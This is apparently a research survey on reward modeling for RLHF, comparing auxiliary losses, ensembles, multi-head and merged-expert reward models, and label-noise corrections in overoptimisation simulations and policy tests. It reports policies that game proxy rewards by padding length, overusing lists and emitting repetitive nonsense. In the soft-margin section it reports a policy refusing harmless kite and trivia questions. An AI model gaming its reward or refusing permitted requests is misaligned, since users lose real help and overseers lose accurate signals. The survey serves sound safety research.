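The evidence conflicts on whether the text head works reliably. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* reports a rerun on the smaller dataset with text-loss weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Accuracy ranged from about 45% to 65% and stayed below that of the plain model. The paper interprets this as evidence that the two tasks conflict. But its main results include previously published scores in which the text head, with a weight of 0.01, is well ahead of the plain model. Since the rerun also tried that weight, the choice of weight can't fully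 explain the discrepancy, and some other difference in training probably matters. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the gains from the text head are promising but not yet reliable.

The joint model was much less sensitive in the same experiment. Its preference head beat the plain model at every weight on the attribute ratings except 10, where it was slightly worse. So extra labels don't guarantee an improvement, since a large enough weight can cancel their benefit.

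### Meta's safety loss

Meta added a different kind of second objective to the safety reward model for Llama 2. Annotators had marked which answer they preferred and whether each answer was safe, and an auxiliary loss trained the model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. The model had no separate head for this, so both objectives acted on the same score.

| Measure on Meta's safety test set (%) | Without safety loss | With safety loss |
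|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| Accuracy, chosen answer safe and rejected answer unsafe | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Accuracy, both answers safe | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| Accuracy, both answers unsafe | 59.5 | 59.9 |
| Recall of unsafe answers | 73.0 | 90.4 |

Recall here is the share of unsafe answers that the model scores below zero, so its rise of 17.4 points isn't directly comparable with the 0.8-point rise in accuracy. Because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the zero point, the recall of 73.0% partly reflects where zero happened to fall. Subtracting a constant from every score would have raised recall, but it would also have pushed more safe answers below zero. Meta doesn't report how many safe answers scored below zero under either version.

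The safety loss makes a score of zero meaningful, which developers need to filter answers with a threshold. Centering can't do this, because both answers in a pair may be dangerous. The accuracy improvement is smaller but probably real, at up to three standard errors, estimated in the same way as for Llama 2's margins.

### Adding heads while holding the data fixed

Adding heads that all predict the same preference requires no extra labels. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) varied the number of heads on a model that scores the steps of a solution. The model picked the best of 16 answers on four benchmarks of problems with images, with three training runs for each setting. Average accuracy was 56.05% with 10 heads, 56.50% with 20, 56.44% with 50 and 56.57% with 100. The gain from 10 heads to 100 is about two standard errors if the benchmarks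 vary independently, and nearly all of it comes from the step from 10 to 20. The comparison starts at 10 heads, so it doesn't show whether 10 are better than one.

Several linear heads would probably improve accuracy less than an ensemble of separate models, because separate models can differ more than heads on a shared network. In the RewardBench table above, an ensemble of three models trained with different seeds beat a single model by 0.3 to 2.8 points. Zhang, Yang and colleagues averaged two models built on different base models, and accuracy on benchmarks with images rose to 82.6%, from 81.0% for the better of the two. On text benchmarks the average scored 80.7%, slightly below the better model's 81.1%.

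Attribute heads are harder to test fairly. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* includes one comparison that holds the labels fixed, but it tests adding a preference head to attribute heads. The paper combines each answer's attribute ratings into one number and uses those numbers to decide which answer in a pair to call chosen, so the pairs contain no information beyond the ratings. Adding a preference head trained on these pairs still raised the average of the attribute heads from 50.0% to 56.3% with one dataset, and from 51.3% to 56.8% with another. Something about learning from comparisons therefore helped. But guessing would achieve 50%, so this may only show that the Bradley-Terry loss helped attribute heads that had learned very little.

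The same datasets don't show clearly whether attribute heads, in turn, help a preference head, because turning ratings into pairs discards information that the attribute heads are still trained on. The preference head's 3.5-point improvement could come from the extra heads or from the finer labels.

The quality of the labels adds to the problem. With the plain loss, increasing the number of pairs from 40,000 to 400,000 raised accuracy by 4.0 points for Gemma and 7.8 for Mistral. Adding attribute heads and 20,000 rated answers to the original 40,000 pairs raised it by 6.8 points for Gemma and 9.3 for Mistral. This larger gain from less data could come from the attribute heads, better labels or both. The ratings came from HelpSteer2, whose annotators worked under unusually strict quality control, and a single-head model might also have improved a great deal if it had learned from their judgements.

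A better control would give the single-head model the same ratings in another form. For example, a developer could turn them into extra preference pairs with soft labels that reflect the difference in ratings, as Kim and colleagues do, and train one head on all the pairs. Another useful control would keep the attribute heads but shuffle the ratings among the answers. The ratings would then no longer describe the answers, so any remaining gain would have to come from the second task regularising the network.

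## Simulations with a known reference reward

A simulation with a known reference reward can reveal what happens when a policy searches for answers that score highly, which held-out accuracy doesn't show. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The one with the highest loss on held-out pairs didn't overoptimise in best-of-n selection, while some with lower losses did.

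### How the simulation works

Gao and colleagues introduced the method. Their reference reward was OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT, and the experiment has five steps:

1. The starting policy writes pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The reference scores both answers, and the experimenters label the higher-scoring one as chosen. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons this way and held out 10% of them.
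3. The experimenters train smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels. Gao and colleagues' proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimise a policy against a proxy, using best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. The reference plays no part in this step.
5. The reference scores the answers that the optimised policy produces.

Any overoptimisation then shows up as a divergence between the proxy and reference scores. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) includes an extreme example. The prompt asks for an example of a company that gives back to the community, but the answer names no company and repeats phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and transparency. Its proxy score was 7.1 and its reference score was −0.9.

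### The rise and fall of the reference reward

Gao and colleagues found that the reference reward first rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fit their curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the effect that eventually reverses it, and each method has its own values. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks, at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. If the formulas still hold well past the peak, the policy loses its whole gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its peak value for best-of-n, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. A developer who stops somewhat late therefore loses only part of the gain.

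Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain, and they note that it probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Better proxies delay or soften the decline. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, so size mainly affected $\beta$. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies stayed close to chance. Training for one epoch on four times as much data improved the proxies, but training for four epochs on the same data did not. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, probably because it started from better answers, but its reference reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

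Aouad and colleagues have since made the effect of data more precise. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain in reference reward grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. The fit explains 97% to 99% of the variation. When data is the limiting factor, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 12%, which leaves plenty of room for a better training method to matter.

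### Ensembles of separately trained models

Coste and colleagues repeated the design with openly available models to test whether ensembles would help. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The reference was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same 46,000 prompts, with differently initialised heads and a different order of examples. In half of the experiment, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They combined the five scores using the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

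Best-of-n selection used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final reference score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Combining the ensemble's scores by taking the minimum or applying a variance penalty led to no overoptimisation with either type of label, but taking the mean did lead to it with noisy labels.

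Those percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. A rise from 1 to 1.5 is a 50% improvement, but adding 1 to every score makes the same rise a 25% improvement. Win rates avoid this problem. The table shows how often, with noisy labels, the ensemble's final answer got a higher reference score than a single proxy's, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Size of each proxy | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | Reinforcement learning, mean | Reinforcement learning, variance penalty |
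|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n selection, most of the improvement comes from averaging, and the penalty adds 3.6 and 1.5 points. In reinforcement learning, the penalty adds 8.2 and 6.9 points, and averaging alone gives almost no improvement with the smallest proxies. This is probably because reinforcement learning can move the policy much further than best-of-n can, towards answers that one faulty member scores too highly. During reinforcement learning with noisy labels, disagreement between the members grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximised the mean, but by only about 20% under a variance penalty.

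In reinforcement learning, the two conservative scoring methods, the minimum and the variance penalty, reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty. A weight of 0.01 was enough and didn't noticeably lower the reference reward. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement. When Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps with the small penalty, the ensembles' results stayed stable.

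The main reinforcement-learning results average three training runs per method, and the other reinforcement-learning plots use one. The three runs repeat only the policy's training, and the single proxies in the comparison are the ensemble's own members, so the results don't show how much a second ensemble of five would differ from the first. The overall benefit is unlikely to come from a lucky ensemble, because it is consistent across proxy sizes, amounts of data and noise levels. But small differences between the scoring rules are only weak evidence that one rule is better than another.

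### Three heads on one network

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether several heads on a shared network could match an ensemble of separate reward models with fewer computing resources. Their proxy reward model was a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT with three linear heads, and the policy was trained on the lowest of their three scores. The reference reward model was the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT. The training data had 25% label noise, and reinforcement learning ran for 15 epochs so that overoptimisation had time to appear.

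With an ordinary single-head proxy, the reference reward rose and then fell. With three heads it fell much less, and the result was close to that of three separate reward models. The paper gives only curves, without final scores, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Coming "close to a full ensemble" also doesn't establish that the two methods are equally good, because each curve averages only three seeds. If both methods vary equally between seeds, their averages must differ by more than about 2.3 times the seed-to-seed standard deviation to be significant at the 5% level. Three seeds can therefore be enough to show that a policy's reference reward collapses under one method and not under another, but a smaller, still fairly large difference could go unnoticed.

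The full ensemble may not have been a strong baseline either. Ahmed and colleagues used three members because, they say, earlier work had found no gain from using four or five. But Coste and colleagues report a noticeable gap between three members and four, and little change from four to five.

The most puzzling part of the result is that the multi-head model needed one epoch of training, while the separate models needed at least three. When Ahmed and colleagues trained each separate model for one epoch, the ensemble failed to prevent overoptimisation. They suggest that the multi-head model copes better with features that the training data doesn't fully determine. A simpler possibility is that the shared network receives a training signal from three heads at once, although these signals may partly cancel out at first. Gao and colleagues found no benefit from extra epochs, but they used a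 different model family and clean labels, so their finding doesn't settle the matter.

Two further comparisons would help explain the multi-head model's advantage. The first is with a single head trained for one epoch. The listed settings suggest that the ordinary proxy trained for three, and if this led it to memorise mistakes in the noisy labels, some of the advantage could come from shorter training. The second is with the average of the same three heads, which would show whether the benefit comes from taking the minimum or from the way the shared network trained.

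### Keeping the text head

A single proxy can also be made more robust without an ensemble. Yang and colleagues tried this with their auxiliary text head, which keeps the network predicting text during reward training. In their simulation, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model labelled 20,000 pairs and later scored the results. The proxies were a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the policy was also a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

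In best-of-n selection with up to 405 answers per prompt, the average reference score of the selected answers rose by 1.5 with the Mistral proxy and the text head. With the plain Mistral proxy, it rose by 0.5, and at high KL divergence it levelled off or fell while the proxy's own score kept rising. The difference was smaller with Gemma proxies.

The plain proxies' flaws showed sooner under reinforcement learning. Their reference scores began to fall early in training, whereas the score with the text head rose along with the proxy score. When Yang and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels, the score with the text head still peaked above 1.0 and declined little afterwards.

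GPT-4o also compared the final policies on 100 prompts. The policy trained with the text-head proxy won 68% of comparisons and lost 27% when both proxies used Gemma, and won 73% and lost 21% when both used Mistral. Each margin is more than four standard errors, counting only the variation from the choice of prompts. The results matter because GPT-4o had no role in labelling the data.

Ensembles did much worse here than in Coste and colleagues' study. An ensemble of three that used the minimum score helped in best-of-n selection, but in the printed examples from reinforcement learning, its policy repeated a few meaningless words endlessly. The two studies are compatible because Yang and colleagues used no KL penalty, and Coste and colleagues had already found that conservative scoring needs a small one. The comparison therefore shows that the text head can work without a KL penalty, but not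 that it would beat a five-member ensemble that had one.

### Merging experts into one model

Fu and Xue try to get the benefit of diversity and then remove the extra computation it requires when the model runs. Their method, UMM-RM, turns an ordinary network into a mixture of experts, in which a router chooses which of several parallel copies of a layer (the experts) process each token. Each expanded layer gets eight identical experts. One is always active with a fixed weight of 0.75, and the router picks two, four or six of the other seven to share the remaining 0.25.

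The experts grow apart as the model trains on preferences. Fu and Xue then merge them into a single layer by averaging their parameters:

$$\Theta_{\text{merged}}=0.75\,\Theta_{\text{shared}}+\sum_{e=1}^{7} g_e\Theta_e,\qquad \sum_{e=1}^{7} g_e=0.25.$$

They learn the weights $g_e$ from 1,000 preference pairs and keep everything else fixed. The merged model has the same shape as an ordinary reward model and takes the same time to score a batch, about 382 milliseconds, compared with about 1,544 for an ensemble of four. Training the merged model takes about two hours, compared with one for an ordinary model and four for the ensemble.

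In reinforcement learning with 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama proxies, the reference reward collapsed under the ordinary proxy. With UMM-RM, it peaked higher and then declined, but stayed well above the ordinary proxy's level. The UMM-RM versions with four and six active experts also generally scored higher than the ensembles of four models.

GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compared the resulting policies. The remaining comparisons in each row were ties.

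| UMM-RM version | Opponent | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six active experts | Policy from the ordinary proxy | 36.4% | 21.3% |
| Six active experts | Starting policy | 36.4% | 29.3% |
| Six active experts | Policy from the ensemble mean | 22.0% | 17.6% |
| Six active experts | Policy from the ensemble minimum | 28.3% | 11.5% |
| Four active experts | Policy from the ensemble mean | 11.8% | 17.1% |

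In the second row, the policy trained by reinforcement learning with the best version of UMM-RM beat the model it started from by only 7 percentage points. UMM-RM seems to have done more to prevent damage than to produce a large improvement. Its lead over the ensemble mean is also small, and with four active experts the ensemble mean does better.

The ordinary models may have been poorly trained, which could make the method they are compared with look more effective than it is. In separate accuracy tests, the ordinary TinyLlama model ranked only 44.6% of pairs correctly on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dataset, worse than guessing, even though it was trained on the same kind of data.

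The experiments also don't clearly show that the model's robustness comes from merging. With six active experts, the unmerged model's reference reward generally kept rising throughout training, while the merged model's reached a higher peak and then declined. The results also depended on the shared expert's fixed weight. At 0.1 the policy exploited the proxy late in training, at 0.9 the final reference score was the lowest of the four settings tested, and 0.5 gave a better final score than the default of 0.75. The merged model takes little compute to run, but developers would probably have to tune this weight.

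### The batch-wise penalty

Hong and colleagues' result concerns hidden vectors inside the reward model. To test whether their batch-wise penalty also leads to better policies, a simulation could compare the reference reward of policies trained using reward models with and without the penalty. Best-of-n selection would be the cleanest test, because changing only the scale or zero point of the scores doesn't change which response is selected.

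### When the reference resembles the proxy

The reference is often a close relative of the models it judges.

| Study | Proxies | Reference | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3 architecture, 3 million to 3 billion parameters | GPT-3 architecture, 6 billion | No noise |
| Coste and colleagues | Pythia, 7 million to 1.3 billion | AlpacaFarm reward model, 7 billion | No noise or 25% reversed |
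| Ahmed and colleagues | OPT, 1.3 billion | OPT, 6.7 billion | 25% noise |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma, 2 billion; Mistral, 7 billion | Mistral, 7 billion | No noise or 25% reversed |
| Fu and Xue | Four models, 0.5 to 1.5 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion | Human preferences |
| Aouad and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6 to 4 billion | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | No noise or noise that depends on the score gap |

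A proxy probably learns the reference's judgements even more easily when the two models are related, so the simulation may understate overoptimisation. The relationship could also favour particular techniques. Yang and colleagues' text head keeps a Mistral proxy close to the original Mistral model, from which the reference also descends, so part of the large gain with that proxy could come from staying similar to the reference. The GPT-4o comparison makes it unlikely that this explains the whole gain, but repeating the experiment with an unrelated reference would be a better check.

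Fu and Xue's version differs more fundamentally because they trained both the proxies and the reference on the same human preferences, instead of using the reference to label the training pairs. A habit of the annotators, such as favouring long answers, could therefore bias both. When the two scores diverge, something has probably gone wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are good.

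Even an unrelated reference may score strange answers unreliably. A heavily optimised policy can produce text unlike anything in the reference's training data, so a low score for that text is partly extrapolation. This matters little when the text is obvious nonsense, but it matters more when experimenters compare two fluent policies whose reference scores differ only slightly.

### Why simulated noise is too simple

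Coste and colleagues reverse a quarter of the labels at random, so every pair is equally likely to be mislabelled. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when every pair has a reward gap of $\log 3$, or about 1.10, no matter how close the two answers' reference scores are. Human labels don't have this uniform error rate. Meta's Llama 2 reward model, for example, agreed with annotators far more often on clear preferences than on near-ties.

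The simulation's 25% label noise corresponds to the noisier end of the range reported for human annotators. Coste and colleagues cite studies in which annotators agreed 60% to 75% of the time. Two annotators who each err independently on 25% of pairs agree with probability $0.75^2+0.25^2$, or 62.5%, while 75% agreement would require an error rate of only about 15%.

Aouad and colleagues used a more realistic rule for noisy labels, drawing each one from the Bradley-Terry model, so mistakes were common when the reference scores were close and rare when they were far apart. Their scaling law held with these labels too.

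But mistakes in all these simulations are independent from pair to pair, so more data can average them out. Real annotators also share mistakes. If most of them prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, every member of an ensemble will learn the same preference, and disagreement between members will not reveal the error. Simulations with random noise are therefore likely to overstate how well ensembles and multiple heads protect against the faults of real preference data. An experimenter could test this by giving the simulated annotators a shared bias, such as a bonus for length, and leaving it out of the reference score used to evaluate the policy.

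### Margins, label smoothing and pairwise centering

Yang and colleagues tested a soft margin in this way, as a baseline in both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. They based each margin on the difference between the two answers' ratings in the original dataset. Best-of-n selection was more robust with the margin than with the plain loss, but less robust than with the text head.

The reinforcement learning results were less encouraging. In one example, a user asks how to get a simple kite into the air, and the policy trained with the margin replies that it can't give specific instructions without a thorough understanding of the user's situation. In another, it declines to answer a trivia question. These are individual examples, but they suggest that the margin led the proxy to reward excessive caution.

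This is only a limited test of margins, because the reference relabelled the pairs. If the reference reversed a pair's original preference, a margin based on the original ratings would no longer describe the strength of the new preference. The design allows a much better test, because the reference provides the exact score gap for every pair. An experimenter could set ideal margins, add controlled errors, and measure how accurate grades must be before margins help. The same data would allow a fair comparison of margins with weights and soft labels.

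Label smoothing performed poorly with Mistral proxies, as the proxy score rose while the reference score fell rapidly in both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues conclude that methods meant to make reward models robust may not work for RLHF. However, their printed formula has the same mistake already noted in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, which reduces it to 0.8 times the plain loss. If the training code matches the formula, the experiment never tested label smoothing, and the poor result shows how much two nearly identical proxies can differ under optimisation. If only the printed formula is wrong, the result is evidence against label smoothing.

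None of the ensemble or single-model studies above compares a proxy trained with the pairwise centering penalty to one trained without it. Gao and colleagues center their proxies only after training.

The most useful test of the pairwise penalty would be on an ensemble that uses its members' minimum reward or a variance penalty, since prompt-specific offsets can distort both. Coste and colleagues don't describe a step that removes these offsets from their five members. Their ensembles still worked well, perhaps because members that share a pretrained network and training data end up with similar offsets. Training the same ensemble with and without centering would show whether the remaining differences in offset matter.

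## Policies trained against the modified reward models

Simulations don't show how well a technique works with real people's preferences. Studies that train or select policies using reward models learned from human preferences can help show this, but their comparisons tend to be small and are usually judged by a language model instead of people.

### Ensembles with shared and separate pretraining

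Eisenstein and colleagues studied how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They compared ensembles of five reward models from a single pretraining run with ensembles of five from different runs.

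Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and writing helpful replies for Anthropic's dialogue data, used human preference pairs. Every reward model for these tasks included the centering penalty with a weight of 0.01. In best-of-n selection, the reward models picked one of 64 summaries or 32 replies. A larger T5 reward model then compared the chosen answer with an ordinary sample from the starting policy. The table gives the chosen answer's win rate when the ensembles used the mean score.

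| Task and size of each reward model | Single model | Five models, same pretraining run | Five models, different runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Replies, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

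Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles whose members shared a run in all six rows. On summaries, the ensemble that shared a run improved on a single model by less than half as much as the ensemble from different runs did.

A developer could instead use the extra computation an ensemble requires to train one larger reward model. An ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models from different runs did worse than a single 770-million-parameter model on both tasks, although the five together have more parameters. An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models roughly matched a single 3-billion-parameter model on summaries and beat it by 1.3 points on replies. Ensembles therefore look most useful when a larger reward model is not an option.

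The judge in these comparisons was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test for the largest reward models using PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on that data. It judged each pair of answers in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. Policies trained against single reward models were again significantly worse than those trained against ensembles on both tasks. Using ensemble members from different pretraining runs improved summaries significantly further, but not replies.

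These results provide little evidence about the effect of centering, because every reward model was trained with it. They do weaken one reason for using it, which is to give the members a shared zero point. The mean is the only rule tested that doesn't need one, and it usually performed at or near the top. With the largest models on summaries, for example, the mean won 90.0% of comparisons and the minimum won 88.3%.

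### How much a KL penalty can do instead

Reinforcement learning optimised more strongly against the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues trained separate policies with different weights on the KL penalty, each for a fixed number of steps that was roughly enough to converge. The table shows the average score the larger reward model gave to replies from policies trained against 220-million-parameter reward models.

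| Weight of the KL penalty | Single model | Same pretraining run, mean | Different runs, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Comparing the methods at the weakest penalty exaggerates the benefit of the ensembles. They look much better than a single model there, but a developer with only a single model would choose a stronger penalty. When each method uses its best penalty weight, the single model scores 1.43. The ensemble with a shared pretraining run scores 1.50, a gain of 0.07, and the ensemble with different pretraining runs scores 1.75, a gain of 0.32.

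The gain was larger for 3-billion-parameter reward models. Their best scores on replies were 2.32 for a single model, 2.56 for an ensemble from a shared run and 2.65 for an ensemble from different runs. On summaries, the scores were 1.73, 2.36 and 2.37 respectively. The two kinds of ensemble were almost level on summaries when they used the mean, but 0.22 apart when they used the median. It is hard to say how much of this is noise.

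The smallest reward models failed on summaries with every ensemble. Even with the mean of five models from different runs, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the score from −0.34 to −0.82. Evaluation with PaLM 2 also showed more overoptimisation than evaluation with T5, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point. Coste and colleagues had been more optimistic about ensembles, but their simulation used random label noise, which averaging handles well.

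### Errors that the ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for habits the policies had picked up. In the dialogue data, about 8% of replies were formatted as lists, with about the same share among preferred and rejected replies. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly half for policies trained against three of the five individual reward models and for the policy trained against the ensemble that averaged all five.

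Summaries roughly doubled in length under the ensemble, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but the policy went far beyond anything in the data. On the third task, which rewarded factual consistency, every policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because making fewer claims reduces the chance of an error.

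The reward models shared these tendencies even though they came from different pretraining runs. Where all five had the same tendency, averaging their scores or penalising disagreement could have done little to correct it.

Eisenstein and colleagues did not test multi-head ensembles. Heads on one network should be even less diverse than five separately fine-tuned models from one pretraining run, which gained only about two points in best-of-n selection. Multi-head ensembles are therefore unlikely to prevent errors that remained even with separate pretraining.

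### Linear heads against adapters

Zhang and colleagues compared three-member reward model ensembles on a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy, using data from AlpacaFarm. GPT-4 judged the policy's answers against those of a GPT-3 baseline. They ran best-of-n selection with ten seeds and PPO with five, and report that ensembles consistently achieved higher win rates than a single reward model. Ensembles of separate models and of low-rank adapters did best in best-of-n selection, while adapter ensembles did best in PPO. Averaging the members' rewards worked about as well as the more cautious rule of subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation from the mean.

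They also tested the PPO policies on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions for which a language model grades answers out of 10.

| Ensemble | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear heads | 4.73 ± 0.22 | 3.67 ± 0.19 | 4.20 ± 0.10 |
| Low-rank adapters | 4.86 ± 0.09 | 3.84 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.12 |

The adapters' lead of 0.15 is about one standard error if the ± values are standard errors, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the win rates.

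The two ensembles differed in training as well as architecture. Zhang and colleagues trained the linear heads and their shared network on AlpacaFarm's noisy simulated preferences and its human preferences together. For the adapters, they first trained the whole network on the simulated preferences, then trained the adapters and heads on the human ones. Training on the better labels last might have helped even without the adapters. A fairer comparison would train the linear heads in the same two stages.

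A third row in the results gives an average of 4.16 ± 0.14 for an "ensemble of single" reward models, but the paper says that such an ensemble needed too much memory for PPO. The row may refer to one ordinary reward model, in which case the linear heads improved the policy by only 0.04, which is well within the noise.

### Estimating preference strength by vote

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) estimates preference strength without human grades, using ten 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on the same Anthropic data in different random orders. The strength of a pair is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, averaged over the ten models. A negative value means that, on average, the models give a higher score to the answer the annotator rejected.

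About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative strength. In one pair, with a strength of −5.86, the user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. A quarter of the labels could plausibly be mistaken, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers only about 63% of the time.

As a check, Wang, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel a validation set. Its labels matched the originals for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength. They also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data, ranked by strength. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. The strongest tenth didn't produce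 the best model, possibly because a model can separate very clear pairs by superficial patterns.

Three methods use each pair's estimated preference strength $\hat\mu$. The adaptive margin subtracts $\hat\mu$ from the pair's score gap $d$. Label flipping reverses the labels of the 10% of pairs with the lowest strength. The third method applies soft labels only to pairs with a negative strength.

The printed formula puts the margin outside the log-sigmoid, where it would be a constant and have no effect on training. The text and results make sense only if the margin is inside, as in the soft margin for Llama 2. If the code also keeps negative margins, they reduce the influence of doubtful labels early in training, much as the act-adaptive margin does.

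The discount shrinks later in training. If the new model reproduced the old models' gaps exactly, every pair would get a push of 0.50. For a suspected error with a gap of −2, this is still less than the 0.88 from the plain loss. For a clear pair with a gap of 5, it is about 75 times the push from the plain loss, so the scores would keep growing.

### Stability came from the labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues then ran PPO for 2,000 steps against each reward model, leaving out the KL penalty to expose any problems. With the plain reward model, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point rose rapidly late in training and fluctuated a lot. Adding only the adaptive margin did not prevent this. Flipping or softening the reward model's training labels stabilised policy training, with KL divergence rising steadily and roughly linearly.

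GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with the policy trained against the plain reward model. The harmlessness test used aggressive prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and the helpfulness test used 100 ordinary prompts.

| Change to the reward model | Harmlessness: win / tie / loss | Helpfulness: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margin | 22 / 72 / 6% | 21 / 58 / 21% |
| Flipped labels | 66 / 24 / 10% | 20 / 60 / 20% |
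| Flipped labels and margin | 59 / 35 / 6% | 28 / 56 / 16% |
| Soft labels and margin | 69 / 24 / 7% | 24 / 60 / 16% |

The margin alone helped somewhat on harmlessness and not at all on helpfulness. Correcting the labels had a much larger effect on harmlessness. Adding the margin to flipped labels raised the net win rate on helpfulness from 0 to 12 points. This gain could be chance, since with 100 prompts the standard error of each net rate is about 6 points. On harmlessness, adding the margin to flipped labels lowered the net rate slightly, from 56 to 53 points.

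The missing KL penalty complicates the comparison. The policy trained with the plain reward model drifted erratically late in training, which an ordinary KL penalty or an earlier checkpoint might have prevented. Some of the advantage of corrected labels may therefore come from a badly configured baseline. A reward model that works under poor settings would still be useful, but it is unclear how much corrected labels would help in a normal training run.

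Selecting a reward model by the usual test, accuracy on the original validation labels, would have led to the wrong choice. The plain and margin-only models scored higher on those labels than the models trained on corrected labels, because they had partly learned to predict the annotators' errors and the validation set contained the same kinds of error. The models trained on corrected labels were steadier and better overall once the GPT-4 labels were included.

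### Does accuracy predict the quality of a policy?

Evidence is mixed on whether benchmarks with cleaner labels better predict policy quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE benchmark, reports a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top reward models and the quality of policies trained with them. When the leading models score close together, their order may depend mostly on how well they fit one benchmark, so this result doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

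Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* to predict performance better. The test has 1,865 prompts, most of them written by people and previously unreleased, which reduces the risk that a model has seen them. For most prompts, the reward model must pick one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the first version. For example, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model that Liu and colleagues trained scored 93.8 on RewardBench and 75.8 on the new test.

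Malik and colleagues report that scores on the new test correlate strongly with best-of-n results. For PPO, they claim only that the scores are "a helpful signal", except when the reward model and the policy were trained from different base models. In that case, the policy can be much worse than the reward model's score suggests. The best reward model on a leaderboard may therefore be a poor choice for a particular policy.

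A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n selection, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between scores.

### Why the spread of scores affects learning speed

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how the distances between a reward model's scores affect learning speed. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to answers sampled from the policy for one prompt. A reward model can rank all the answers correctly and still have low variance if it gives almost the same score to the answers the policy is likely to produce.

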